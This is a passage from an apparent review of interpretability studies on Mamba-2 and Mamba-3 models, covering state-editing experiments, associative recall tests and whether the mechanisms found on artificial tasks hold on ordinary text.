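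A harder test required the model to reason with the new concept. For example, after the researchers replaced Brazil with Mexico, the model should answer "Spanish" when asked for the country's language. The exchange produced the right answer in only 7 of 90 trials on Mamba-2. The stronger method often made models name the new concept instead of answering the question. On Mamba-3, it produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials when the researchers edited only the state, and in none when they also edited the residual stream.

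The low success rates may partly reflect the choice of task. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so it may often have been unable to answer the new question either. Questions that are difficult for a large transformer can be a poor test of how a small recurrent model uses its state.

### Do the mechanisms hold on ordinary text?

A mechanism that explains a model's behaviour on random pairs or on sentences about John and Mary may contribute little when the same model processes a news article. Several of these studies checked their results on other text, but not all of those checks tested the mechanism.

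Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the largest model did best, as the theory suggests, although accuracy didn't consistently increase with size among the smaller models. This test covers only the models' answers. A random eight-letter key almost certainly spans several tokens, so joining each token to the one before it would not be enough to link the key to its value. The researchers say nobody has yet established whether their formula applies to language modelling.

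The steering and decoding methods are more closely connected to ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues trained the tuned lens on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and measured how well it predicted such text. Mohan and colleagues also used the Pile to choose which components to amplify, so those components matter for ordinary prediction. Wang and Reid fitted their lens to 1,000 Wikipedia passages, but their evidence about what the state contains comes from specially written prompts.

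Bick and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they looked for the mechanism itself in models trained on general text. The heads that mattered for MMLU also mattered for benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and dialogue. But they disagreed with Arora and colleagues about the main result. Mamba and the transformer retrieved information in much the same way in the pretrained models, whereas the two architectures had used different methods in the small models trained on random pairs. Bick and colleagues attributed this difference to the set-up and warned that artificial tasks may reveal mechanisms that don't generalise.

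Results on the tree task suggest a reason for the disagreement. When keys and values were always neighbours, Mamba relied on its convolution, which reaches back only a few tokens. When the distance varied, Mamba could also learn a two-layer method like the transformer's. The distance between related words also varies in ordinary text and in the answer options of MMLU. Arora and colleagues suggest this may explain why researchers find transformer-like mechanisms in Mamba models trained on natural language.
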